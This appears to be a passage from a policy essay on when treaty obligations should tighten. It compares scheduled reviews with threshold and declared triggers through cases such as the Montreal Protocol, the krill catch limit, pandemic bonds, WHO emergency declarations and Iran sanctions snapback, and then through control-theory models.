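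A feasible date would also have less effect under the Paris Agreement, because each government would decide separately whether to put it in its pledge, whereas one decision under the Montreal Protocol changed the schedule for every industrialised country at once. Binding collective targets can't fully explain the difference, since the Kyoto Protocol also had them and failed to keep the largest emitters under limits. The power to outvote a reluctant country by a two-thirds majority may matter less than it appears. In July 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat warned that a vote on committee membership would be the first under the treaty. If the two-thirds rule helped, it did so by making holdouts more willing to join a consensus.

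Trade measures and money better explain why countries joined and stayed. Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) restricts trade in controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. Barrett has argued that these restrictions made membership more attractive as more countries joined, because outsiders lost suppliers and customers. They also made it harder for producers to escape a limit by moving abroad. In Harstad's model of climate bargaining, by contrast, deep cuts give countries a reason to leave.

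The threat of trade restrictions may not be necessary for most members. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers the climate-warming refrigerants called HFCs, has 173 ratifications even though its ban on trade with outsiders does not begin until 2033. But governments know the ban is coming, so it could already be influencing them.

China and India did not sign in 1987. Both argued that richer countries had caused the damage and should help pay for the alternatives. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of complying, with a first budget of $160 million and another $80 million if those two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but the trade restrictions were starting to take effect in the same years, and nobody can fully separate their effects.

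The CFC ban was also a very good bargain for the United States, which had the most influence over the talks. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1987 cuts would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin-cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had acted alone, the agency put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion. Because the benefits so far exceeded the costs, almost any reasonable treaty design might have led to a phase-out.

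A phase-out was therefore likely at some point, but the reviews probably made it happen sooner. They gave the parties regular chances to act as the evidence or the substitutes improved. A panel could tell the parties how early a ban was practical, and they could set the new date in a single schedule. Trade limits and funding then made the tighter schedule manageable for countries that might not otherwise have joined. Without affordable substitutes, scheduled reviews seem to lead mostly to further study and exemptions, as they have for nitrous oxide and aircraft halons.

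### The CFC-11 emissions that the four-year cycle did not find

CFC-11 was used mainly in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, and the worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen steadily, as old foam and equipment leaked less each year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 levels had slowed by about half after 2012. They used air measurements from NOAA's network of remote stations, which collects samples every year regardless of the treaty's review dates. To check whether a change in winds could explain the slowdown, they compared the measurements with atmospheric models and with other gases. They concluded that emissions had probably risen by 13,000 tonnes a year,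 give or take 5,000, and that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. Rigby, one of the scientists involved, puts the increase at about 10,000 tonnes a year in a blog post, *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*.

In May 2019 another team, led by Rigby, used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Campaigners had already found Chinese foam makers using the banned gas, and the Chinese government had begun inspections and raids. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their 2008–2012 average.

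The damage was limited. In response to the 2018 paper, EFCTC, a European industry group for fluorocarbon producers, calculated that the extra emissions had added about 1 percent to the chlorine in the stratosphere. It said that emissions continuing at that level would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery. But the increase had lasted more than five years before anyone published evidence of it, and it was reversed within two years of publication. Most of the delay was in detection, so more frequent meetings would have saved little time without better data.

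A tighter schedule would not have helped, because the limit on CFC-11 was already zero. The problem was noncompliance, which the countries' own reports could not reveal. A trigger based on reported production would also have missed it.

The four-yearly assessment is also slow to take in unexpected findings. NOAA's timetable for the 2026 edition runs from a discussion paper in 2024 to delivery on 31 December 2026, and journals had to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June 2026. A discovery made that July would normally have to wait for the next edition, around 2030. However, the panel's co-chairs can take urgent findings straight to the annual meeting (WMO, *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*, 2026).

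The parties have not closed the gaps in air monitoring. The stations that located the Chinese emissions happened to be downwind of them, and many parts of the world have no station close enough to do the same. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed adding stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements with the host countries and adopted no decision. The air also contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports can account for. Factories release this powerful greenhouse gas when making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The parties asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

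## What happens when a threshold or a declared event sets off the obligation?

In August 2025 the Antarctic krill fishery closed about a day after the fleet reached its catch limit. But the World Bank's pandemic insurance paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people in Congo, because too few people had died in any other country. Both triggers were set to fire automatically when numerical thresholds were met. Other triggers depend on a declaration by an official or a government. The people who make these declarations can consider facts that the drafters did not foresee, but they can also delay an unwelcome decision, and in the cases below they delayed for months or years.

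### A catch limit that closes the krill fishery

CCAMLR set its limit of 620,000 tonnes of krill a season in 1991 by adding together the largest catch ever recorded in each fishing area, according to its report on the fishery, so the limit has little to do with how many krill there are. The total catch limit at the time was 1.5 million tonnes, and members wanted to keep the fleet from taking all of it from one small part of the ocean. A survey in 2000 estimated that the region held 56 million tonnes of krill, of which 620,000 tonnes would be about 1 percent. The greater danger is local, because ships can deplete the krill where penguins, seals and whales feed even when krill are plentiful elsewhere.

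The limit on the total catch did not control where ships fished, so in 2009 the members added a second rule to spread the catch. The fleet could take at most 25 percent of the 620,000 tonnes, or 155,000 tonnes, from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula, up to 45 percent from each of two other areas, and up to 15 percent from a fourth. These shares add up to 130 percent, which left the fleet some choice of where to fish. From 2013 to 2024, the catch near the Peninsula was between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes every season.

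The limit on the total continues until the members agree on a replacement, whereas the rule on shares expired unless they renewed it. CCAMLR decides by consensus, so a single government could preserve the limit by objecting to a change and end the rule on shares by objecting to its renewal. In October 2024 the members failed to agree on another one-year extension of the shares. Oceanographic's *Krill or be Qrilled* reports that China and Russia blocked it, though some participants also blamed a late push by the UK and Australia for tighter restrictions.

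In the following season the fleet took 359,000 tonnes near the Peninsula, more than twice as much as the year before. CCAMLR's scientific committee concluded that this could not have happened under the old shares, although sea ice and krill movements may also have influenced where the ships went (CCAMLR, 2025). An industry group had promised to keep to the expired shares voluntarily, but the minutes of the October 2025 commission meeting record that this "had not occurred" (CCAMLR, 2025). Chile said its ships had left the Peninsula once the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes, but they were a very small part of the fleet.

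The limit on the total catch worked almost exactly as its drafters intended. Crews measure the indicator themselves, reporting their catch for each five-day period within two days of its end. CCAMLR's secretariat adds up the figures and announces a closing time, without a vote by governments. Under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 31-02* (2007), every vessel must have its fishing gear out of the water by then. The monthly figures suggest that the catch passed the 620,000-tonne limit on about 31 July 2025, and the fishery closed on 1 August, four months before the season's end. The final total was 624,918 tonnes. The excess was less than 1 percent of the limit, or about a day and a half of fishing at July's pace.

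The scientific committee advised that the 620,000-tonne limit on its own "is not precautionary", because ships can now take all of it from one place. China replied that fleets naturally gather where the fish are and that the concentrated catch had done no ecological harm. Russia pointed out that the members had already accepted a far higher limit as safe, and wanted scientific criteria for harm before spreading the catch. At the October 2025 meeting, the UK proposed new shares under the existing total, and Norway proposed a limit of 668,000 tonnes for the Peninsula area alone. Chile refused to support any increase in the total unless the commission also created a marine protected area there. The members adopted none of these proposals.

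After the second early closure, in August 2026, the members again left the rules unchanged. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) reports that key members agreed to hold an extra meeting to prepare revised krill rules for adoption in 2027.

The default gives governments that want more krill a reason to negotiate, but it does nothing to restore the shares. A government content with 620,000 tonnes caught wherever its ships prefer to fish loses nothing if the talks fail again.

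### Pandemic bonds and the deaths that did not count

The krill trigger was simpler in one respect, because the catch was both the thing measured and the thing limited. For epidemics, the World Bank had to find numbers that would stand in for a country's need for help. It launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 had shown how slowly governments raise money for an outbreak (World Bank 2020). In 2017 it added insurance, partly in the form of bonds. Investors earned interest on the bonds but would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met a list of conditions, and the money would then go to poor countries. Although these were financial contracts rather than treaty obligations, they are useful evidence because they used the kind of numerical trigger for epidemics that governments have left out of WHO's emergency rules.

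The payout conditions for the World Bank's pandemic bonds differed by disease. For influenza, the bonds required at least 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). For Ebola, they required at least 20 deaths in each of two countries within a set time. Investors wanted to know exactly when they would lose money, and some asked about bodies carried across a border. The list of conditions grew long because the Bank wanted to pay countries quickly while investors wanted to keep collecting interest.

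An Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo killed more than 2,200 people there between August 2018 and June 2020. Uganda had only a handful of cases, all in people who had come from Congo, so the outbreak never met the two-country condition and the insurance paid nothing. A World Bank official told Strohecker in 2019 that the Bank had structured the bonds to cover cross-border events. By that standard the trigger worked correctly, but a large outbreak in one very poor country was also an emergency. Under the 20-death condition, the insurance would not pay if health workers succeeded in stopping the disease at the border. The facility also had a separate cash fund that officials could release at their discretion, which paid for part of the response in Congo.

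The World Bank's pandemic insurance paid late for COVID-19, even though the disease had spread to many countries by March 2020. The Bank dated the start of the outbreak to 31 December 2019, and according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*, the earliest possible report on whether all the conditions had been met was due on 9 April. On that day AIR Worldwide, the firm that did the calculation, found that cases in eligible countries were not growing fast enough to trigger a payment. The decision bound both the Bank and the investors, and by the time Gulf Times reported it, more than 100,000 people worldwide had died. A later calculation found that the outbreak had met every condition on 31 March, and the facility then allocated $194 million to more than 60 countries, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic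 bonds*. The allocation averaged about $3 million per country and came three and a half months after the outbreak began.

The growth condition was meant to screen out diseases that were already fading. GlobalCapital's *China's Covid-19 clampdown scuppers pandemic bond payout* suggests that China's success in suppressing the virus delayed the payout, apparently by slowing the rise in reported cases. If the calculation pooled countries, a fall in China could have hidden growth elsewhere. Limited testing was another problem. It was surely part of the reason that the poorest countries the facility covered had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world total, by 31 March.

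The Bank dropped its plans for a second bond and closed the facility in April 2021. Another GlobalCapital article, *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end*, blamed the complexity of the conditions for both failures and argued that the basic idea was worth keeping. Simpler conditions would probably have led to payouts sooner, but also more often, so investors would have demanded higher interest.

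### How large a surge in imports is large enough?

Governments cannot settle such a conflict as simply as buyers and sellers of insurance, who can agree on a price. An argument over a threshold contributed to the collapse of a ministerial meeting in the Doha Round, the world trade talks that began in 2001.

The Doha Round talks aimed partly to lower the maximum tariffs that countries could charge on farm imports. Many developing countries wanted a "special safeguard mechanism" that would let them raise tariffs temporarily if a surge of cheap imports threatened their farmers. This trigger would have loosened an obligation instead of tightening it, but parties have much the same incentives to argue over the number in both cases. In 2005 ministers agreed that the mechanism would have "import quantity and price triggers" but left the details, including the numbers, for later, which made the safeguard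 easy for everyone to accept. VoxEU's *The botched Doha Round negotiations on a Special Safeguard Mechanism* traces the eventual breakdown to this decision.

Ministers meeting in Geneva in July 2008 had to decide how far imports must rise before a country could charge extra duties. A draft text allowed these duties once a year's imports exceeded 110 percent of their average over the preceding years. The hardest question was when a country could raise its tariff above the ceiling that had applied before the Doha Round. Pascal Lamy, the head of the World Trade Organization (WTO), proposed a threshold of 140 percent. *Safeguards deal rift jeopardises Doha trade talks* (Kanth, 2008) reported that the Indian minister wanted 115 percent and the American negotiator would not go below 140. About 100 developing countries backed India's position, according to *WTO talks near collapse as delegates ponder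 what comes next* (Khor, 2008).

If a country imports an average of 200,000 tonnes of rice a year, India's proposal would let it exceed the old tariff ceiling once imports passed 230,000 tonnes, while Lamy's would make it wait until they passed 280,000. A farmer who has lost a local market to the first 30,000 extra tonnes would find Lamy's safeguard close to useless. But exporters had reason to fear false alarms, because the lower thresholds would have allowed some countries to raise tariffs in response to ordinary growth in trade. If the average covers the previous three years, imports that grow by 5 percent every year will exceed 110 percent of it. Passing India's threshold would take steady growth of a little over 7 percent a year, and passing Lamy's would take about 19 percent.

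The dispute over the percentage was about how strong the new tariff limits would be. A government that dislikes an obligation can accept it in principle and then insist on a threshold that makes it easy to escape. For an obligation to tighten, it can insist on a threshold that it never expects anyone to reach.

Extra conditions can make a safeguard as hard to use as a higher threshold would. Some negotiators wanted a "cross-check", which would let a country use the safeguard only if import prices were falling while volumes rose. South Centre (2009), a research body set up by developing countries, calculated that more than 85 percent of import surges over 110 percent would fail this test.

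The talks failed over more than one percentage. South Centre's *The WTO's Mini-Ministerial of July 2008* (2008) lists the safeguard as only one of many unresolved issues. In *The special safeguard fiasco in the WTO*, Wolfe (2009) also rejects the explanation that India and the United States simply clashed, and points out that ministers had never discussed the safeguard's principles or commercial implications before that July. If anything, this strengthens the warning for drafters, because the ministers had postponed a disagreement about the safeguard's purpose and then faced it as a disagreement about numbers, at a meeting with nine days to settle everything.

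### Who decides that an outbreak is an emergency?

Governments avoided that kind of argument in the International Health Regulations by relying on the judgment of WHO's Director-General instead of a number. An outbreak counts as an international emergency if it is extraordinary, risks spreading disease to other countries, and may need a coordinated response. Because a risk of spread is enough, the Regulations have no equivalent of the two-country condition that blocked the Ebola insurance.

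WHO was slow to declare its first Ebola emergency. It announced the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned within days that the spread was unprecedented. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, four and a half months later, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. The Associated Press later published internal emails in which WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance in 2015 called the delay unjustifiable. Earlier action would probably have saved many lives, though a declaration alone would not have supplied the beds and staff that the three worst-hit countries lacked.

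WHO showed the same reluctance in Congo. Its emergency committee met four times between October 2018 and July 2019 and advised against a declaration even in June 2019, after the disease had reached Uganda. Committee members feared that other countries would respond with travel and trade bans, which would harm the economy and make the outbreak harder to control. WHO declared an emergency on 17 July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began and three days after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border.

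WHO acted much faster on COVID-19. It learned of the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January, when fewer than 100 of the roughly 7,800 confirmed cases were outside China. An independent panel later concluded that WHO could have acted about a week earlier. The panel was more critical of what followed, describing February 2020 as a lost month in which many governments waited to see what would happen. Many reacted more strongly on 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal meaning in the regulations.

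The amended International Health Regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, create a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists conditions that include a threat of spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems. Because a high risk of these harms is enough, the Director-General can act before hospitals are full. The new level may help get governments' attention, but the recommendations that follow are still not binding. The Director-General also still makes the decision, and will face the same pressure from countries that expect to lose trade and tourism.

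The amendments bound every state from September 2025 unless it notified WHO of a rejection or reservation before 19 July. The United States and a few other countries rejected them. South Centre (2025) contrasts this opt-out procedure with the one for WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, which can enter into force only after countries ratify it. With 196 states in the regulations, waiting for each parliament to approve the amendments would almost certainly have taken much longer.

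### Sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes otherwise

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a much tougher reversed default and gave no state a right to opt out of the result. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return. Western governments worried that Iran might break the limits once the sanctions were gone. Restoring them in the usual way would take a new resolution, which would need at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Russia or China could be expected to veto it.

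The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal arranged for the Security Council to vote on continuing sanctions relief rather than on restoring sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, any participating state could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". All the earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief, which needed nine votes and no veto (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia could not block the return of sanctions because restoring them required no resolution. Any one of Britain, France and the United States could veto continued relief and so restore the sanctions against the wishes of the other 14 members.

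France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions relief failed, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin on 26 September, as Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported. The sanctions returned the next evening. Nobody had to use a veto, but the default still made the difference, because if the nine members had needed to pass a resolution restoring sanctions, Russia and China could have vetoed it.

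The procedure took 30 days, but the Europeans waited six years to begin it after international inspectors reported in July 2019 that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. That report came a year after the United States pulled out and restored its own sanctions. The Europeans waited mostly because they hoped to save the deal and knew that using the procedure would end what was left of it. They acted less than two months before their right to use it was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. The deadline seems to have forced their decision, since evidence of violations had not led them to act earlier.

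Russia, China and Iran say the sanctions never validly returned. They argue that the Europeans had not kept their own commitments under the deal and so lost the right to complain of Iran's breaches, an argument that Security Council Report (2025) recorded during the September debates. They also say the Europeans skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) notes that the resolution's paragraph on the 30-day clock mentions only the notification and the waiting period. That wording appears to favour the Europeans, who had in any case begun the dispute procedure in January 2020. But the resolution named no court or panel to decide who was right.

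The United States had made the first attempt in August 2020, giving notice under the same resolution two years after announcing that it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members said that a country that had left could not use a right that belonged to participants, and nearly every government continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. The wording and the default were the same in 2025, but more governments accepted that the country giving notice was entitled to do so.

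A reversed default can therefore remove a veto over the legal outcome, but governments still have to enforce that outcome. UN sanctions work only if customs officers stop cargoes and banks refuse payments, and a country that considers the sanctions void can tell its customs officers and banks to ignore them. The krill closure was easier to enforce because the governments whose ships had to stop fishing all agreed that the limit applied.

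### Why automatic triggers miss and declared triggers wait

Two of the outbreaks allow a direct comparison, since WHO and the World Bank were both responding to them. For COVID-19, WHO's declaration came 30 days after the first report, while the bonds' conditions took 91 days to be satisfied. For Ebola in Congo, the declaration took almost a year, but the insurance never paid at all. The official was faster than the formula both times, which is the opposite of what most people would expect from an automatic trigger. (The comparison is not quite fair to the bonds. A false alarm would have cost investors their capital, whereas WHO was only issuing advice.)

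The krill closure shows that automatic triggers need not be slow. Its drafters wanted to limit the catch and measured it directly. The bonds' designers cared about the need for aid but had to measure reported cases and deaths, and they guessed wrong about the form a serious outbreak would take. The krill rule still failed when the ships all moved to the same place, because a limit on total tonnage could not detect that. Automatic triggers are most likely to miss dangers that take a form their drafters did not anticipate, which is also a worry for any fixed list of AI incidents.

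Declared triggers mostly fail because officials delay the declaration. In 2014 and in the Iran case, officials had the relevant facts long before they acted on them, so better measurement would have saved little time. They hesitated because a declaration would itself do harm, such as reducing the affected countries' trade or ending the nuclear deal. That harm was sometimes a good reason to wait. But it tends to grow with the severity of the obligations, so officials may be especially slow to make a declaration that sets off severe ones.

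The Iran procedure suggests a partial remedy. People still judged Iran's conduct, but the consequence was automatic, so politics could delay the start of the process but not stop it from finishing. Any one participant could begin it, which made it harder for a reluctant majority to prevent action. This also raised the risk of false alarms, because a single government could restore sanctions without proving its case to anyone.

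| Trigger | Who measures | Who decides | Default | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krill catch limit | Ships' crews; the secretariat adds up their reports | Nobody; the secretariat announces the closure | The 620,000-tonne limit stays | About a day in 2025 | Early closures in 2025 and 2026, but a doubled catch near the Peninsula |
| Pandemic bonds | Health authorities count cases and deaths; a private firm does the calculation | Nobody; the calculation is final | No payout | Three and a half months for COVID-19 | $194 million for COVID-19, nothing for Ebola in Congo |
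| Doha farm safeguard (proposed) | The importing country | The importing country | Normal tariff limits apply | None, because it never took effect | Ministers could not agree on the threshold |
| WHO emergency declaration | States and WHO | The Director-General | No emergency | Four and a half months for Ebola in 2014, 30 days for COVID-19 | Recommendations that states could ignore |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | International nuclear inspectors | Any participant could start the clock | Sanctions return | Six years before notice, then 30 days | Sanctions returned, but Russia, China and Iran reject them |

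## What does theory say about acting on a schedule or on a signal?

When a quantity drifts unpredictably, correcting it whenever it strays too far works much better than correcting it equally often on fixed dates. This result comes from control theory, the engineering study of how to keep machines and processes on target, and it assumes a single controller who can always see the quantity. Treaties have many parties, the evidence is uncertain and expensive to gather, and some governments would prefer that escalation never be triggered, all of which affects how far the result applies.

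### A third of the error for the same number of corrections

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, studied a quantity that moves at random and that a controller can return to its target instantly. In the aquifer example, this could be the gap between the current cap and the cap the four countries would choose with perfect information. Suppose the gap starts at zero and is equally likely to move in either direction, with its variance growing by σ² a year. After t years, its expected square is σ²t.

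If the countries close the gap every *h* years, its expected square climbs steadily from 0 to σ²h, so the mean squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 h}{2}$$

Suppose they instead close the gap whenever it reaches *r* in either direction. Its expected square grows by σ² a year and must equal r² at the moment of correction, so corrections come r²/σ² years apart on average. Between corrections, small gaps are more common than large ones. The probability falls in a straight line from a peak at zero to nothing at ±r, and averaging the squared gap over that triangle gives

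$$\frac{r^2}{6}$$

The comparison is fair when both methods make the same number of corrections, which requires h = r²/σ². The schedule's mean squared error is then r²/2, three times the trigger's.

Let σ be 4 million cubic metres, and suppose the countries meet every four years. Their mean squared error is 16 × 4 / 2 = 32, or a typical error of 5.7 million cubic metres. A trigger at 8 million also fires every four years on average, but its mean squared error is 64 / 6 = 10.7, or a typical error of 3.3 million. To do as well on a schedule, the countries would have to meet every 16 months. With the trigger, the gap also never exceeds 8 million, whereas on the four-year schedule it would be larger than that at the end of nearly a third of the periods.

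The schedule does worse because some meetings are held when the gap has hardly moved, and when the gap grows quickly, everyone still has to wait out the full four years. Åström and Bernhardsson also give a ratio of 4.7, but that compares the trigger with a controller that spreads each correction over the whole period, whereas the ratio of three isolates the effect of timing. According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), later studies proved that this type of trigger is optimal for random drift when the average rate of measurement is limited.

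A trigger has no advantage over a well-timed schedule when the right cap falls at a constant rate, however fast. If the right cap falls by exactly 2 million cubic metres every year, a trigger at 8 million fires every four years, on the same dates as a four-year schedule, and the errors are identical. If it falls ten times as fast, a schedule with dates ten times as close together still matches the trigger.

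A trigger does better than a schedule when the speed of the trend is unknown. Suppose the right cap will fall by either 1 million or 3 million a year, with equal probability. A trigger set at a deviation of 6 million would fire every six years in the slow case and every two years in the fast one. A schedule with the same expected number of corrections would require a meeting every three years. The schedule's mean squared error would be 25 percent higher than the trigger's on average, and more than twice as high if the fast trend occurred. Åström and Bernhardsson also found that triggers have a larger advantage when deviations cause further deviation, especially if corrections are far apart.

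Slow procedures shrink the trigger's advantage. If every correction takes two years to enter into effect because parliaments have to ratify it, the gap drifts equally under both methods during that time, which adds 2σ², or 32, to both mean squared errors. The schedule's error rises to 64 and the trigger's to about 43, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. (This assumes that the trigger accounts for corrections agreed but not yet in effect.) A treaty might also need a minimum time between corrections, so that ministers do not have to meet constantly. That seems to reduce the advantage less, since *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems* (2008) finds that triggers with a minimum gap can still produce smaller errors than a schedule, with fewer corrections.

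Triggers can lose their advantage when there are many parties and each monitors only its own number. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) models a group of agents that try to stay close to one another while each drifts at random. When any agent strays a set distance from its last agreed position, all agents return to a common point. In simulations, the trigger did clearly better than the schedule in small groups, but the schedule overtook it somewhere between 30 and 55 agents. Changing the threshold distance did not affect the comparison.

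When triggers do worse than a schedule in a large group, a likely reason is that some member is always about to cross the line, and that member's reading reveals little about the others. The cause is still being studied, but the evidence so far points to the lack of pooled information. If that is right, a treaty with 190 parties should avoid triggers that any one country's figures can set off, and use a pooled indicator such as the total krill catch. Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer (2022) found in *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus* that triggers can also do worse than a schedule when the agents make heavy use of a shared communication channel. A small treaty secretariat that received many alarms at once might have a similar problem.

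### When looking and changing both cost something

Constant monitoring is not always necessary. Åström and Bernhardsson also considered checking frequently and correcting only if the quantity has left its permitted range. This works almost as well as constant monitoring if checks are much more frequent than corrections. But in a treaty, a single check can require a scientific assessment that takes hundreds of authors years to complete.

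*Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) examines what a firm should do when checking is expensive. The firm in the model wants to keep its price close to the most profitable level, which drifts at random. It pays one cost to find out what that level is and another to change its price.

If a firm pays to check its price but not to change it, it should check at equal intervals and change the price every time, which is pure periodic review. If changing the price is costly but checking is free, the firm should watch constantly and act when the gap between its price and the ideal price reaches a limit, which is a pure event trigger. When both are costly, the firm should combine the two by checking from time to time, changing the price only if the gap is outside a band, and using what it finds to decide when to check again.

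With no trend in the best price, the waiting time after a check that finds a gap *p* inside the band is approximately

$$\hat{\tau} - \left(\frac{p}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{\tau}$ is the wait after a full correction. Suppose the aquifer countries normally wait four years and σ is again 4 million. If a review finds the cap 4 million away from the right level, but still inside the band, the next review should come after three years. A gap near the edge of the band is more likely to cross it soon, so it makes sense to look again earlier.

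How often to review also depends on what a review costs. When reviewing is the only cost, the best interval between reviews is proportional to the square root of that cost and inversely proportional to σ. Reviews should therefore happen half as often if each costs four times as much, and twice as often if σ doubles.

Real firms seem to review their prices more often than they change them. In surveys from the early 2000s, the median firm in the euro area reviewed its price 2.7 times a year and changed it once. The survey answers were coarse, and Alvarez and colleagues consider an estimate of between one and two reviews per change more reliable. Still, many sensible reviews end with no change, so a treaty review that leaves the obligations unchanged has not necessarily failed.

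Rare reviews don't prove that evidence is expensive. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2011, published version) note that a firm may rarely check whether its price is right because changing the price costs so much. Similarly, governments might commission few assessments if they expect never to agree on a new obligation. An easier procedure for changing the rules, such as the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, could then make more frequent assessments worthwhile.

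When inflation is high, the firm in the model can also do better by raising its price in fixed steps between checks, much as the ozone treaty required cuts in CFCs on set dates. When inflation is low compared with the cost of changing a price, the firm does better to wait for its next check.

I think the basic distinction between what it takes to review a policy and what it takes to change it applies well to treaties, as does the advice to review again sooner when the decision at the last review was close.

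The rest of the model applies less well to treaties, because the firm knows what it wants and decides alone. Parties to a treaty often disagree about the right level, so how hard it is to change it depends on who would lose from the change. The firm also closes the whole gap whenever it acts, whereas governments can end a review having closed only a small part of it, as they did in the latest round of Paris pledges. In the model, errors in both directions are equally bad, but a long error in one direction could ruin an aquifer for decades.

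### How sure should the parties be before they act?

When errors in one direction are worse, the parties need to decide how much evidence is enough. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each measured against what the right choice would have cost. If the probability of danger is *p*, escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and holding back has an expected cost of pM. Escalating is cheaper when

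$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose an unnecessary cut in pumping would cost the four countries $20 million, and failing to cut when seawater is seeping in would cost them $180 million. They should then cut pumping once the probability of seepage exceeds 20/(20 + 180), or 10 percent.

The countries have to work out the probability of seepage from the readings at the monitoring wells. Suppose seepage is under way in 5 percent of the periods they test. When there is seepage, 80 percent of readings are above 250 milligrams. When there is none, storms still push 10 percent of readings above that level. Out of 1,000 tests, 40 will be high with seepage and 95 will be high without it, so the probability of seepage after a high reading is 40/135, or about 30 percent. That is well above the 10 percent threshold for cutting, so the countries should cut, even though about 70 percent of such alarms will be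 false. A trigger with many false alarms can still be a good one if misses do much more harm than false alarms.

The rule assumes that the parties must decide now. If they can wait six months for another reading, and storms affect each reading independently, a low second reading would bring the probability down to just under 9 percent, so they would no longer cut. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if six more months of seepage would cause less than about $8 million in damage.

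Parties that agree on the evidence can still disagree about what to do. If a false alarm and a miss would each cost one country $6 million, it will want to act only when the probability of a real problem is above 50 percent, and it will oppose a cut that makes sense for the group at a lower probability. Some of the Doha dispute over import surges was probably a disagreement of this kind.

Officials may also weigh false alarms and misses differently from the public. An official who would take the blame for a false alarm, but share the blame for a miss with many others, has a reason to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. This could explain part of WHO's delay over Ebola. AI companies that judge whether their own models have crossed a danger threshold have a similar reason to hesitate.

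### Renegotiating to share uncertain gains

Governments may also be unsure who will gain most from an agreement, even if they agree about the danger. Koremenos models this uncertainty in *Loosening the ties that bind*, where planned renegotiation lets the parties correct a lopsided division of the gains.

Suppose an agreement will bring two countries a total of $10 million a year for 20 years. The split will be 9 to 1, and each country is equally likely to get the larger share. Each expects $100 million on average, but under a permanent agreement the unlucky one gets only $20 million. If they renegotiate after five years and move to an equal split, the unlucky country gets $80 million and the lucky one $120 million. The average is still $100 million, minus the cost of the talks, so a cautious government might sign the renegotiable agreement but not the permanent one.

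The lucky country has a reason to accept an equal split if the agreement would otherwise end, but not if the old terms would continue. This helps to explain why negotiators combine renegotiation with a limited duration. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, ran for 25 years before its parties held a conference to decide its future, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Koremenos's *Loosening the ties that bind* studies this treaty in detail and concludes that its parties faced the kind of uncertainty in the model and adopted the solution the model predicts.

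A trigger would work poorly for this problem because the parties would have to agree on how to measure who was gaining, and each would want to appear to be losing. If talks start on a fixed date, no party has to prove a grievance first.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Some dangers have a natural threshold, such as a level of pumping beyond which seawater floods an aquifer. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) argues that, in theory, treaties can easily coordinate countries to avoid a known threshold if the benefits of avoiding it are high compared with the costs. This holds even when countries are unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but coordination typically collapses when they are unsure where the threshold lies.

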